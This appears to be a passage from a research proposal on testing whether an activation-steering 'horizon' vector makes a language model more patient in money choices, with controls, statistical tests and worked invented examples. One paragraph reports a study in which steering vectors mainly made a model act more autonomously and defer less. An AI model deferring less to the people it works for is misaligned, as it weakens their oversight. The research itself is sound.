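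There is a case for running the experiment with reasoning on. Tak and colleagues found that models violated basic axioms of rational choice more often with reasoning off, and they argue that steering without reasoning is largely cosmetic for many tasks. Mráz and Shenk provide a counterexample, having found large effects on money choices with reasoning off. A smaller second run with reasoning on would show whether the results of the first carry over.

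### Control conditions

The controls are alternative vectors, which the experimenter adds at the same layer and positions as the horizon direction, and written instructions.

| Control | How to make it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Draw at least 19 random directions and give them the same length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| Shuffled labels | Randomly swap long-term and short-term answers before subtracting | The effect comes from general features of the training text |
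| Risk | Contrast answers that accept a risk with answers that avoid it, with no delays | The vector changes trust in a future payment |
| Abstract style | Contrast strategic and operational answers with the same dates | The vector carries an answer register |
| Urgency | Contrast calm and urgent answers with the same dates | The vector removes time pressure |
| Later option | Contrast instructions to pick the later and the sooner date, whatever the amounts | The vector carries a later-option bias |
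| Patience instruction | Ask for more weight on future money in the prompt | None: it shows the pattern to expect from patience |

A single random vector per layer, as Mráz and Shenk used, is not enough. With 19 random vectors, a horizon direction that was no better than random would still beat them all about one time in 20. Its effect should be compared with the spread of the random effects, not with zero, because random vectors can have a consistent effect. Xu and Sun found that random vectors moved answers toward the Kantian theory in all three models, apparently because any disturbance of that size lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian score.

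The later-option vector needs the most care. Its training offers should include both receipts and payments, and the later option should be the better one in exactly half of them. Otherwise the vector could encode the option's value as well as its date.

At the same length as the horizon direction, the style, urgency and later-option vectors may change choices less simply because they are weaker. The experimenter should therefore also run each of these vectors at the strength that produces the same shift as the horizon direction on one-year receipts, if such a strength exists. Any remaining difference in the frame gaps then can't come from the overall size of the effect.

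Mráz and Shenk did not compare their vector with prompting. To make this comparison, the experimenter should prepare several instructions of increasing strength, starting with "give future money slightly more weight", and use the development offers to find one whose effect matches the vector's. A plain instruction to be patient may change the model's choices more than the vector does. When Tak and colleagues told a model to act afraid, it refused every gamble, so they could no longer estimate its loss aversion from its choices.

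Comparing an instruction to be patient with an instruction to choose the later payment regardless of its value tests the method itself, because we know what both instructions mean. If the frame gaps can't distinguish a model told to be patient from one told to pick the later payment, they can't distinguish the corresponding vectors either.

Six versions, four presentations, 12 offers and 80 templates make 23,040 prompts per condition. The experimenter could run 17 conditions in full: no steering, four strengths of the horizon direction, two strengths of each of the five constructed control vectors, and two instructions. Adding 19 random vectors, each on 20 of the templates, would bring the total to about 500,000 prompts. Mráz and Shenk's main money experiment used about 55,000 prompts and took roughly 24 hours, so this one might take a little over a week on similar hardware, or less if the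 experimenter reads only the letter probabilities.

### Estimating rates in each frame

For each template, frame and condition, the experimenter fits the discount rate k, the choice sensitivity s and the later-option bias c to the 12 log odds. Three invented offers show how the data separate them:

| Offer | Log odds of waiting |
|---|---|
| $42 today or $42 tomorrow | 0.49 |
| $42 today or $84 tomorrow | 2.56 |
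| $42 today or $84 in a year | −0.54 |

Discounting hardly matters over one day. Doubling the later sum raises the log odds by 2.07, so s is about 2.07 / ln 2, or 3. With equal sums the value difference is nearly zero, so the remaining 0.49 is almost entirely c. Subtracting c from the third value and dividing by s gives −0.345, which equals ln 2 − ln(1 + 365k), so k is about 0.005. Real data will not fit so neatly, so s, c and k should be estimated from all the offers at once.

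The experimenter also needs a simpler estimate that ignores the bias. In the example, with a one-year delay, the model switches when the later sum is about 2.39 times the sooner one. That switching point alone gives a rate of (2.39 − 1)/365, or 0.0038. The predictions for the frame gaps refer to this simple rate, which includes the effect of the bias, so a bias can make a gap grow or shrink. If steering changes the gap in simple rates while the k from the full fit stays the same in both frames, a bias is the better explanation.

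The loss version needs the choice model's equation for payments. When the model would accept a later sum no larger than the sooner one, the simple rate is zero or negative and has no logarithm. The experimenter should report how often this happens in each condition and compare the log odds directly for those offers, because excluding them would remove the templates on which steering worked best.

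### Testing for a change, and for no change

The quantity of interest is the interaction of steering and frame. For template i, with frames A and B, it is

Δᵢ = [ln k_A − ln k_B] with steering − [ln k_A − ln k_B] without steering

The average of Δᵢ over templates estimates how much steering changes the frame gap. A mixed regression of ln k on frame, steering and their interaction, with separate effects for each template, estimates the same quantity and handles missing values better.

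The template is the sampling unit, so 80 templates count as 80 observations, however many prompts each one contains. Each template has 288 prompts per condition, all sharing the same story and quirks. Treating them as independent could make the standard error up to 17 times too small. Xu and Sun likewise averaged all the answers to a situation into one value and, after the first eight situations, added 24 more to check their main result.

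Several hypotheses predict that a gap will stay the same. An equivalence test can support such a prediction by checking whether the data rule out every change large enough to matter. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment can produce one even if the gap changes. The experimenter sets a margin in advance, such as 0.2, and calls the gap unchanged only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the average change lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A change of 0.2 in the gap means the ratio of the two discount rates changes by about 22 percent.

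Suppose the Δᵢ have an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With 80 templates, the interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.14, and the gap counts as unchanged. With 20 templates, it runs from about −0.14 to 0.24, so the experimenter can't say either that the gap changed or that it stayed the same.

If the true change is zero, 40 templates give about a 62 percent chance of passing the equivalence test, and 80 give about 95 percent. A true change of 0.1 lowers the chance with 80 templates to about 56 percent.

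The standard deviation of 0.5 is an assumption to check on the development templates. Each Δᵢ combines four estimates of ln k. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.6 across templates and the four are independent, Δᵢ has a standard deviation of 1.2, and the experiment would need about 460 templates for the same power. The standard deviation of Δᵢ falls to 0.5 only if the four estimates correlate at about 0.83. Matched wording should produce a high correlation, because a template that makes the model impatient in one frame will usually do so in the other, but nobody has measured this correlation.

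The margin must also be smaller than the changes that the rival explanations predict. This is easy for the delay/speed-up effect. If the frames act by a constant push, halving the underlying discount rate could raise the gap from 0.7 to 1.5, a change far larger than the margin. But in the front-end delay example, halving k shrank the gap by 0.39, while the bias that moved the reversal to the same day increased it by only 0.14. With a margin of 0.2, that increase would count as no change. The experimenter would need stronger steering or a margin nearer 0.1, and halving the margin requires four times as many templates.

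With four anomalies, several strengths and many controls, some differences will appear significant by chance. The experimenter should choose one steering strength for the main test before running it, correct for the number of anomalies, and label everything else as exploratory. To compare a control vector with the horizon direction, the experimenter can subtract the control's Δᵢ from the horizon direction's Δᵢ for each template and apply the same test to the results. This shows whether the two vectors change the frame gap differently or are equivalent within the margin.

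## Testing whether frames act through the direction

Steering can change a frame gap even if the unsteered model doesn't use the vector's direction. For example, adding a horizon direction might shrink the date/delay gap through a mechanism that ordinary wording never activates. The result would then not explain why a date makes the unsteered model more willing to wait. To test whether the frame acts through the direction, an experimenter has to measure how far a change of frame moves the activations along that direction, and then intervene by the same amount.

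Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that successful steering can be misleading. They trained a language model to track a state that changes with each move in a series, and to write down the new state each time. When they edited the activation at one written state without changing the text, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 percent of cases. A steering vector made from averaged activations produced the intended next state in 64 percent of cases, but at most 13 percent of its squared length lay in the few dimensions that the first edit had used.

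In two ordinary language tasks, the steering vectors that worked were far larger than the activation differences produced by changing the prompt. Shih and colleagues compared prompts containing correct examples of a task with prompts containing the same examples scrambled. At the layer they steered, the difference in activations had a median length of 2.74 in a Qwen model and 0.78 in a Llama model. The effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times longer, respectively. When scaled down to the length of the prompt-induced difference, they had less than 2 percent of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations into every later layer. Shih and colleagues used one task per model and chose settings where steering worked well, so these ratios may not hold for horizon directions.

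Mráz and Shenk used steering strengths from 8 to 128 in the money task, but they did not measure how far a change of frame moves the activations along their vector. If a change of frame typically moves the activations by 3, even the weakest steering in that task moved them more than twice as far.

### Three measurements on a matched pair

Two unsteered prompts differ only in their frame, A or B. Their activations at a chosen layer and token are h_A and h_B, and the model's log odds of waiting are L_A and L_B. The gap G is the average of L_B − L_A over many templates. G is in log odds, which are easier to track through an intervention than the logarithm of the discount rate.

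The projection p = h · d̂ measures how far an activation h lies along the horizon direction d̂. The natural shift δ is the average of p_B − p_A. To count as a response to the frame, δ should be clearly larger than the shifts from paraphrasing within one frame.

Natural-size injection adds this shift to the prompts in frame A:

h_A + δ d̂

If the log odds rise by I on average, the direction reproduces I/G of the gap. As a check, subtracting δ from the prompts in frame B should lower their log odds by a similar amount.

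Removal makes the projection the same in both frames by replacing each activation with

h − (h · d̂ − m) d̂

where m is a fixed value. If the gap falls to G′, the share of the gap that depends on the direction is 1 − G′/G. Setting m to zero deletes the component completely, which may push the activations well outside their usual range. Setting m to the average of the two frames' projections removes only the difference between them.

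Removing the direction can also shrink the gap merely by making the model's choices less sensitive overall. The experimenter should therefore check that larger later sums and longer delays still change the log odds as much as before, and that removing random directions does not change the gap.

Shih and colleagues found that copying the correct prompt's activation into a single layer at the last token had almost no effect, but copying it into all the later layers made the model choose the right answer every time. Later layers can presumably recover the original information from earlier tokens. So if removing the direction at one layer and token has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

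If Qwen3-32B turns a time horizon into a choice at the same relative depth as the smaller model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied, it does so in roughly layers 32 to 43 of 64. The experimenter should measure the projection before and after these layers, and test removing the direction at several layers and at every token from the frame's first word onward.

These tests are worth running only if the model shows a frame gap. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 finding by Ge and colleagues that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain-loss wording. Other models can be very sensitive to it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), gain-loss wording changed the category of advice in 32 percent of cases across seven models. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", so a forced choice could easily miss them, but they should still appear in the log odds. Putting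 the probabilities into a standard form cut the rate of changes from 34 to 7 percent. Rewriting money offers in a similar way could confirm that a gap comes from their wording, but it would not identify the direction inside the model that carries the gap.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. It compares the base and date versions from the matched prompt set, which offer $42 today or $63 in 240 days. The log odds of waiting are −0.60 with the duration and 0.20 with the date, so the gap is 0.80. At the chosen layer, the average projection is 4.0 with the duration and 7.0 with the date, so δ is 3.0.

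| Intervention | Log odds, duration | Log odds, date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Add 3 to the duration prompts | −0.48 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Set both projections to 5.5 | −0.54 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Add 20 to the duration prompts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Injection raises the log odds for the duration prompts by 0.12, which is 15 percent of the gap. Removal reduces the gap from 0.80 to 0.68, also 15 percent. If the choice sensitivity is 3 and there is no later-option bias, the frame gap in the logarithm of the discount rate falls by nearly the same share, from 0.72 to 0.61. About a seventh of the date's effect therefore acts through the direction, and the rest acts in some other way.

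In the last row, a vector of length 20 closes the gap exactly, but it is nearly seven times as long as the shift that the date produces. An experimenter who tried only large strengths and skipped the natural-size test might wrongly conclude that the date works by moving the model along the horizon direction.

The two shares agree here because the log odds change in proportion to the shift, but they may differ in a real model. Injection might reproduce much of the gap while removal leaves it intact, for example if the frame can affect the choice by several routes and any one of them is enough. Removal might also shrink the gap when injection does nothing, if the direction matters only in combination with something else that the frame changes. The experimenter should report both shares and calculate each from the averages over all templates, because averaging the shares of separate templates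 would give too much weight to templates with gaps close to zero.

### What each hypothesis expects

Under the semantic-association hypothesis, large sums and future dates should move the projection toward the long term, and adding "$0 now" should move it toward the short term. Injection should then reproduce much of the gap, and removal should shrink it. A shift in the projection is weak evidence on its own, especially for dates, which may well move the projection without affecting the choice. A shift for large sums would be stronger evidence, since an amount of money does not refer to time.

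If the direction carries the discount rate, the prediction depends on how the frame works. If a date or a large sum lowers the discount rate itself, the projection would move and removing the direction would shrink the gap, as under the association hypothesis. But if the magnitude effect comes from comparing absolute differences in money, the projection would hardly move and removing the direction would leave the gap intact, even though the direction carries the discount rate.

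The three measurements alone therefore can't distinguish patience from association. A clear negative result is evidence against association as the source of that frame's effect, but it is compatible with patience. A positive result is compatible with both, and could also fit the answer-register hypothesis if large sums prompt the model to give more careful advice.

Repeating the injection at different delays, and with payments as well as receipts, would give more information. Suppose the natural shift lowers k from 0.005 to 0.004 and the choice sensitivity is 3. The table compares the resulting changes in the log odds of choosing the later option with the changes from a constant push toward that option, which association might produce.

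| Wait | Lower k, receiving | Lower k, paying | Constant push, receiving | Constant push, paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | +0.003 | −0.003 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| 1 year | +0.42 | −0.42 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| 10 years | +0.63 | −0.63 | +0.42 | +0.42 |

A bias toward the later option would look like the constant push. As with ordinary steering, the payments best distinguish this bias from patience. Real effects at their natural size may be much smaller than these, so the comparison would need many templates.

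### A valence direction that steers but carries little

In the closest existing study, *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined valence rather than temporal preference. They tested whether a direction represents how good or bad an outcome is for the model. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used. The model moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried it to a tile that either added or subtracted 15 points. In half of the runs, the model was told three steps in advance where the wind would take it. The researchers built the direction by subtracting the average activations after bad outcomes from those after good ones, and then collected four kinds of validity evidence.

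For convergent validity, the direction should work however the prompt words the outcome. Li and colleagues fitted it on outcomes given as signed numbers, where it separated good outcomes from bad ones with a score of 0.670 (0.5 is chance). On outcomes described in a sentence it scored 0.648, so it kept 87 percent of its advantage over chance. In the other three models they tested, the direction kept at least as much.

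A direction has discriminant validity only if things that should be irrelevant don't affect it. If it measures the value of the outcome, an earlier announcement shouldn't matter once the model has been given the result. But a direction fitted on announced outcomes scored 0.830 on other announced outcomes and only 0.580 on unannounced ones, keeping 24 percent of its advantage over chance. In replayed transcripts, replacing the earlier announcement with its opposite reversed the separation between good and bad outcomes, while swapping the sentence about where the model had landed reduced it by only 18 percent.

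The evidence was mixed on nomological validity, which is whether a measure relates to other quantities as theory predicts. In three of the four models, the difference between good and bad projections grew as the announced event came closer, as anticipation should. In Gemma-3-4B, it shrank. The direction also added almost nothing to predictions of how much reward was still to come.

To test causal validity, Li and colleagues both injected the direction and removed it. Adding the shift that an announcement naturally produces changed 3.8 percent of the model's actions, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1 percent. The announcements themselves changed about 41 percent of actions when the news was bad and 24 percent when it was good. Adding three times the natural shift changed about 21 percent of actions, and six times changed about half, so an experiment using only large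 shifts would have made the direction look much more important than it is.

Removing the direction had almost no effect on the model's response to the announcements. The difference between its actions after good and bad news fell from 0.313 to 0.303, or about 3 percent. The removal did change 8.2 percent of individual actions, so the intervention was not simply too weak to matter. In Gemma, equalising the projections reduced the difference from about 0.51 to 0.45, but deleting the whole component changed roughly half of all actions, which is a good reason not to set m to zero in the horizon test.

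The share might still be low because the researchers intervened only at the token where the model was about to choose, so it could have recovered the news from earlier text. Removing similar directions at three layers gave much the same result, reducing the difference by 1.8 percent. But after the researchers trained the model on mazes with reinforcement learning, the same procedure reduced the difference by 19 percent. The test can therefore detect a model's reliance on such a direction, which makes the result for the original model more convincing. A share measured in one version of a model may also not hold after further training.

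A horizon direction could fail in the same way, and the same checks would apply. An experimenter could fit the vector on text with durations and test it on text with calendar dates. The delay and speed-up frames can test whether earlier context affects the projection, since both present the same two payments but differ in which one the user expects. If the projection after an identical offer depends strongly on that expectation, it measures more than the delays on offer.

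### Time wording in the FRAGILE benchmark

The *FRAGILE* benchmark, which *Framing Matters* describes in full, tests how often rewording changes a model's decision when the facts stay the same. It contains 24,070 moral, medical, legal and role-conflict decisions. Rewording flipped a reported average of 28.6 percent of decisions. The rates for the three main models were 28.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 21.9 percent for Mistral-7B and 32.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, which average 27.6 percent, one point below the reported figure.

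Temporal frames describe the options in short-term or long-term language. They flipped 30.2, 23.0 and 37.9 percent of decisions in the three models, compared with 23.3, 15.9 and 19.8 percent for ordinary paraphrases. So the temporal wording itself may account for only 7 points in two of the models and 18 in the third. *FRAGILE* reports that flips follow the intended direction. But with temporal frames, the short-term wording always described the option the model had originally rejected, so almost any flip, even one caused by random disturbance, would have been in that direction.

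*Framing Matters* also reports that simple activation interventions, including a standard steering method and random noise, made the models more sensitive to framing. With noise, the overall flip rates rose to about 36 percent in all three models. For the temporal frames, noise raised the flip rate in Mistral from 23.0 to 29.3 percent, but lowered it in Llama from 30.2 to 27.0 percent and in Qwen from 37.9 to 26.7 percent. Since noise can raise or lower framing sensitivity, a change after removing a horizon direction is weak evidence unless it is compared with the effect of removing random directions.

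The study's most relevant result for the removal test comes from its remedy, which combines an instruction to judge by core values, a steering vector for those values, and the removal of four directions. The researchers found these directions by comparing activations with and without temporal and vivid wording. In Llama, the full remedy reduced temporal flips from 30.2 to 13.3 percent, while the instruction and steering vector without the removal increased them to 45.6 percent. Comparing 13.3 with 45.6 percent exaggerates the effect of removal, because the other two parts alone did worse than no remedy.

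A fairer comparison leaves out the value steering. The instruction with removal gave 12.5 percent temporal flips, while a similar instruction alone gave 21.2 percent. This suggests that removing the activation differences a frame causes can reduce the frame's effect. But the four directions came from the frames themselves, so the result doesn't show that removing an independently built horizon direction would do the same. Measuring how much of these directions lies along a horizon vector would be a simple first check.

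### Swapping whole activations between frames

A more drastic intervention replaces the entire activation. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two models two versions of each multiple-choice question, one asking for the correct options and the other for the incorrect ones. Each prompt ended with an added token that had no learned meaning. The researchers copied the activation at that token from one version into the other, across a band of layers.

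This changed accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points and raised the overlap between the questions a model got right in the two versions by 1.2 to 5.3 points, which is too little to show that it reliably flips answers. These figures understate how many individual answers changed, because some went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

It is also odd that accuracy rose in all eight comparisons after the swap. If the copied activation carried the effect of the framing, the two versions should have traded scores. On one set of questions, the model GLM-4-9B scored 66.5 percent when asked for correct options and 68.7 percent when asked for incorrect ones. After the swap, it scored 69.2 and 72.4 percent. The swap must have done something besides transferring the effect of the framing, perhaps giving the model the benefit of reading the question both ways.

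Gao and colleagues found that the same swap at the last ordinary word of the prompt, without the added token, barely changed the responses. Some sites evidently influence the responses much less than others. An experimenter can therefore swap the whole activation at a site to see whether it is worth testing before removing a horizon direction there.

In the invented example, suppose that copying the whole activation from the date prompt at the chosen layer raises the log odds for the duration prompt from −0.60 to −0.10. The swap reproduces 0.50 of the 0.80 gap. The horizon direction's 0.12 is 15 percent of the full gap but 24 percent of the part the swap reproduces. If the swap had changed nothing, a failed removal at that site would have provided little evidence about the direction.

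The swap must happen before the last layer. The final activation at the last token fixes the probabilities of the answer letters, so copying it would reproduce the whole gap whatever its cause. The method suits frames that keep the offer the same, such as dates and durations. It is less useful for the magnitude effect, because the copied activation would also contain information about the larger sums.

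## Reading the results

The experiment produces choices about receipts and payments, choices in which the later sum is smaller, and a set of frame gaps for each condition. The frame gaps are the easiest to misread, so the experimenter should look at them last.

### The order of checks

1. Can the model still write coherent text at this strength?
2. Does it still refuse dominated options, such as $21 tomorrow instead of $42 today?
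3. Do its choices still respond to the amounts as sharply as before?
4. Does the effect of steering reverse when the sums are payments?
5. What happened to each frame gap?

If the model fails any of the first three checks, the experimenter should lower the steering strength and start again. If it fails the fourth, that suggests a bias, which the frame gaps can help confirm.

It is hard to judge coherence from one-letter answers. At layer 40 and a strength of +128, Mráz and Shenk could parse all but 0.52 percent of the money answers, yet the same vector and strength made the model's travel plans worse. They suspect the text was starting to lose coherence. The experimenter should therefore collect some longer answers at every strength and have another model rate their coherence. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) accepted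 a setting only if its average coherence was at least 75 out of 100, which would be a reasonable rule here too.

The unsteered model is the right baseline for dominated options because it will sometimes accept them too. With a choice sensitivity of 3 and no bias, it takes the $21 in 11 percent of answers. A higher rate after steering could come from a bias toward the later option or from lower sensitivity, and the third check distinguishes the two. Doubling the later sum should raise the log odds of waiting by 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1. If it still does so after steering, sensitivity is intact and a bias is the more likely cause.

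In a test similar to the fourth check, Shih and colleagues kept a task the same but changed which output label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. A horizon vector could have the same defect, so the experimenter could also ask for the letter of the option to turn down. If the vector changes patience, its effect on the letters should then reverse.

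### Three invented result sets

The numbers in this example are invented. They come from the choice model without noise, so real results would be less tidy. The unsteered model has a sensitivity of 3 and no bias. Its discount rate is 0.005 for small sums with durations, 0.0025 for large sums and 0.003 for small sums with dates. The simple discount rate is the rate calculated from the switching point alone, and each result set uses the steering strength that halves this rate for small receipts.

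| Measure | Unsteered | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains: waits 240 days for $63 instead of taking $42 today (%) | 24 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Losses: pays $63 in 240 days instead of $42 today (%) | 76 | 55 | 89 | 74 |
| Dominated option: takes $21 tomorrow instead of $42 today (%) | 11 | 11 | 24 | 16 |
| Magnitude gap (log rates) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| Date gap (log rates) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

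**The results in Set A favour patience.** The model waits more often for money, postpones bills less often and refuses the dominated option as often as before. A prudent answering style that shifted choices equally toward waiting for money and toward paying bills early would also give 45 and 55 percent, but it would raise the two gaps to 1.30 and 0.87. A style whose effect grew with the wait in the right way could still produce these results. The most useful further test is therefore to give the sooner reward a strategic purpose and the later reward a routine one. If steering then moves choices toward the sooner reward, the conclusion changes from patience to an answer register.

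The set B results suggest a later-option bias. Steering makes the model postpone more bills and accept half the money a day later. Both gaps grow, although the discount rates in the full fit stay the same. But the sooner option in these offers is always "today", so the vector might be pushing the model away from that word. The experimenter can check by offering a choice between $42 in 10 days and $21 in 11 days. If the bias is toward later options in general, the steered model should still choose the $21 about 24 percent of the time. If that share falls back to 11 percent, the bias is specific to "today".

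**Set C combines a change in discounting with a bias.** If the vector had changed only how the model discounts gains, as the first two rows alone suggest, the other three rows would have stayed at their unsteered values. In the choice model, half the sum of the log odds for gains (−0.19) and losses (1.03) is the bias, 0.42, and half their difference implies that k has fallen from 0.005 to 0.0035. The bias accounts for about 44 percent of the shift in the log odds for gains.

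The best further test for set C is to remove the horizon vector's component along the later-option control vector, then find the strength that again gives 45 percent for gains. If the dominated rate returns to 11 percent and the rate for losses falls to 55 percent, the horizon vector was a patience vector mixed with a removable bias. If both the bias and the change in k remain, the control vector does not capture the source of the bias, and the verdict is still a mixture.

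### False erasure and false reproduction

A frame gap can vanish, persist or appear for reasons unrelated to patience.

| Apparent result | Possible cause | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly erased | Choices at the limit of the grid | The gap returns at longer waits |
| Anomaly erased | Noise | Doubling the later sum has less effect than before |
| Anomaly erased | A constant answer | Reversing the options changes every choice, or the model also takes dominated options |
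| Anomaly reproduced | Recalled textbook items | The gap appears only with familiar amounts, or only for famous anomalies |
| Anomaly reproduced | Two features moving together | Dominated options or payments don't fit patience |

The grid can hide a gap between small and large sums. If steering divides the model's discount rates by 20, the indifference multipliers at 240 days are 1.06 for small sums and 1.03 for large ones. The twelve-ratio grid proposed for the experiment has no ratio between 0.77 and 1.19, so written choices would give the same switching point for both. At ten years the multipliers are 1.91 and 1.46. The grid's ratio of 1.85 falls between them, so the switching points would differ.

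Noise shrinks gaps measured in percentage points. In the unsteered example, a fall in sensitivity from 3 to 0.5 would cut the magnitude gap from 21 points to 4 without changing either discount rate. Estimates of the discount rate avoid this distortion but become less precise as noise increases.

A model that always answers "A" can look indifferent. Over all four presentations, it chooses the later reward exactly half the time in every frame, so there is no gap between frames. Within a single presentation, it chooses the later reward either always or never, so the experimenter should inspect the presentations separately before averaging.

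If steering made the model more patient, different anomalies should change in different ways, whereas if it made the model draw more on the discounting literature, the well-known anomalies should all become more human-like at once.

Two features that change together can also cancel out, leaving an anomaly the same size. In the earlier front-end delay example, halving k lowered the gap from 1.04 to 0.65. Adding a later-option bias of 0.64 at the same time would bring it back to 1.04. Someone expecting patience to shrink the gap would wrongly conclude that k had not changed. The bias would still be visible in the dominated option, because the model would accept half the money a day later in 19 percent of answers instead of 11.

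A steering vector can change traits other than the one it is named for. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built five vectors for separate traits, including persistence and risk calibration, and measured each one's effect on all five traits. Every vector mainly made the model act more autonomously and defer less. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. A horizon vector could similarly change both patience and a general willingness to recommend action, and either change could affect the discounting anomalies.

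### Reliability and the number of prompts

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and the opposite effect on many individual prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B, with 250 training examples and 500 test prompts for each. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the prompts, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours.

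If horizon steering were similarly unreliable, the experiment would need many templates just to establish its direction. If the effects are normally distributed and a third are negative, the average effect is 0.43 standard deviations, and detecting it with 80 percent power takes about 42 templates. The 80 proposed for the main test are enough, though detecting a change in a frame gap may well take more. The experimenter should also report the share of templates that move the wrong way, because an average of zero could mean that nothing happened or that half the templates moved in each direction.

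Training on more examples makes a vector more stable, but it doesn't ensure that the vector represents the intended concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors trained on subsets of 500 examples with the vector trained on all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 examples and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the full set included each subset. Still, Mráz and Shenk's 400 questions are probably enough for a stable vector. But vectors for the same behaviour had cosines as low as 0.07 when they were trained on different types of prompt. This is another reason to build a second vector from training answers in a different style.

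Researchers disagree about whether they can predict success from the training activations. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours and found no relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how strongly the trait appeared (r = −0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets. Their predictor was

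SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples)

where μ is the difference between the two means.

The two results are compatible, because a large difference helps little if the examples are widely scattered. The studies also measured different outcomes. Bas and Novak had a model rate free text, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how steadily the scores of multiple-choice answers rose with steering strength. Braun and colleagues' results support the second study, since they found that steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way.

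An experimenter can compute both agreement and SNR before steering, and weak values would be a reason to rewrite the training answers. Strong values are little evidence that the vector represents patience. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's synthetic data, SNR tracks how well the vector recovers the feature that separates the two sets of examples. If the long-term answers are consistently more strategic, that feature could include their strategic style.

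### Layer, strength and transfer

Steering at the middle layer, the usual default, can fail completely. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applies the model's own output matrix to each layer's activations and measures how often the correct next token ranks first. In 24 controlled pairs of concepts across five models, the highest rate at any layer predicted steering strength, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In a demonstration with two small models, steering from "London" to "Paris" worked at the layer chosen by this method and had no effect at the middle layer.

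This method suits the horizon test less well because the letter of a money answer can be read only after the model has largely made its choice. The method would therefore favour layers where the vector acts on the answer instead of the valuation. It seems safer to choose the layer using the development offers and require it to pass the first three checks.

As steering strength rises, models first invent facts that fit the steering target and then repeat words associated with it. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) reports this pattern in summaries written by thirteen models from three families. Quality fell substantially beyond a strength of 2, where 1 is the natural length of the difference between the two means, but it fell less in larger models. Invented facts matter for the money task because a model might make up a reason to wait, such as interest that isn't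 part of the offer, while its text still reads well.

Bas and Novak found that traits appeared most strongly at low to moderate strengths and then faded. Average coherence was 49 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting, though the steering average may include strengths well above the best one. For their vegan persona, vectors built from more examples still worked at higher strengths. In the horizon test, the vector's original length is a sensible strength at which to start searching for those that halve and quarter the discount rate. Mráz and Shenk rescaled their vector to length one, so future studies should also report the original length.

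Success on the training task does not reliably predict success on other tasks. Subbiah and colleagues built vectors for 36 writing traits in two models, tuned them on short questions and applied them to summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, although tweet style became stronger. Different models judged the two settings on different scales, which may explain part of the change. The weaker transfer is another reason to tune the strength on money offers. The experimenter should also run the first three checks separately in each frame, since a strength that is safe for receipts may be too high for bills.

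Results from one model also should not be assumed to hold for others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. Shih and colleagues found that specificity also varied between models. In Llama, their target vector had an effect of 0.82, and no comparison vector of the same length exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the target vector had an effect of 0.54, but three vectors built for other purposes had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. Comparing the target vector only with random vectors would have missed this lack of specificity, because the one random vector tested in Qwen had an effect of only 0.18.

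### Controls that share the vector's direction

Some comparisons with controls are encouraging. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering at 109 combinations of settings and found an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction. Average gains were near zero for random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels, and random vectors that disturbed the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. This last control is stricter than matching length, because vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

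*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) got a less favourable result when it also matched disturbance. Its vector, meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, had an effect of 4.23. None of the 320 random vectors had an effect that large, but 5 percent of them had effects above 2.35, more than half the size of the vector's. Four of the 320 vectors built from randomly reversed labels had larger effects than the vector, so it failed the preset test against that control.

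All four shuffled vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, with cosines above 0.80. Reversing some labels does not remove the original direction when the differences between paired examples mostly lie along it. In the horizon test, closer agreement among the training differences makes the vector more likely to work, but it also makes some of the shuffled vectors more similar to it or its negative. The experimenter should therefore report the cosine of each shuffled vector with the original. If only the closely aligned ones change the frame gaps, their effects are not evidence that the horizon vector is nonspecific.

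### Are human anomalies the wrong standard?

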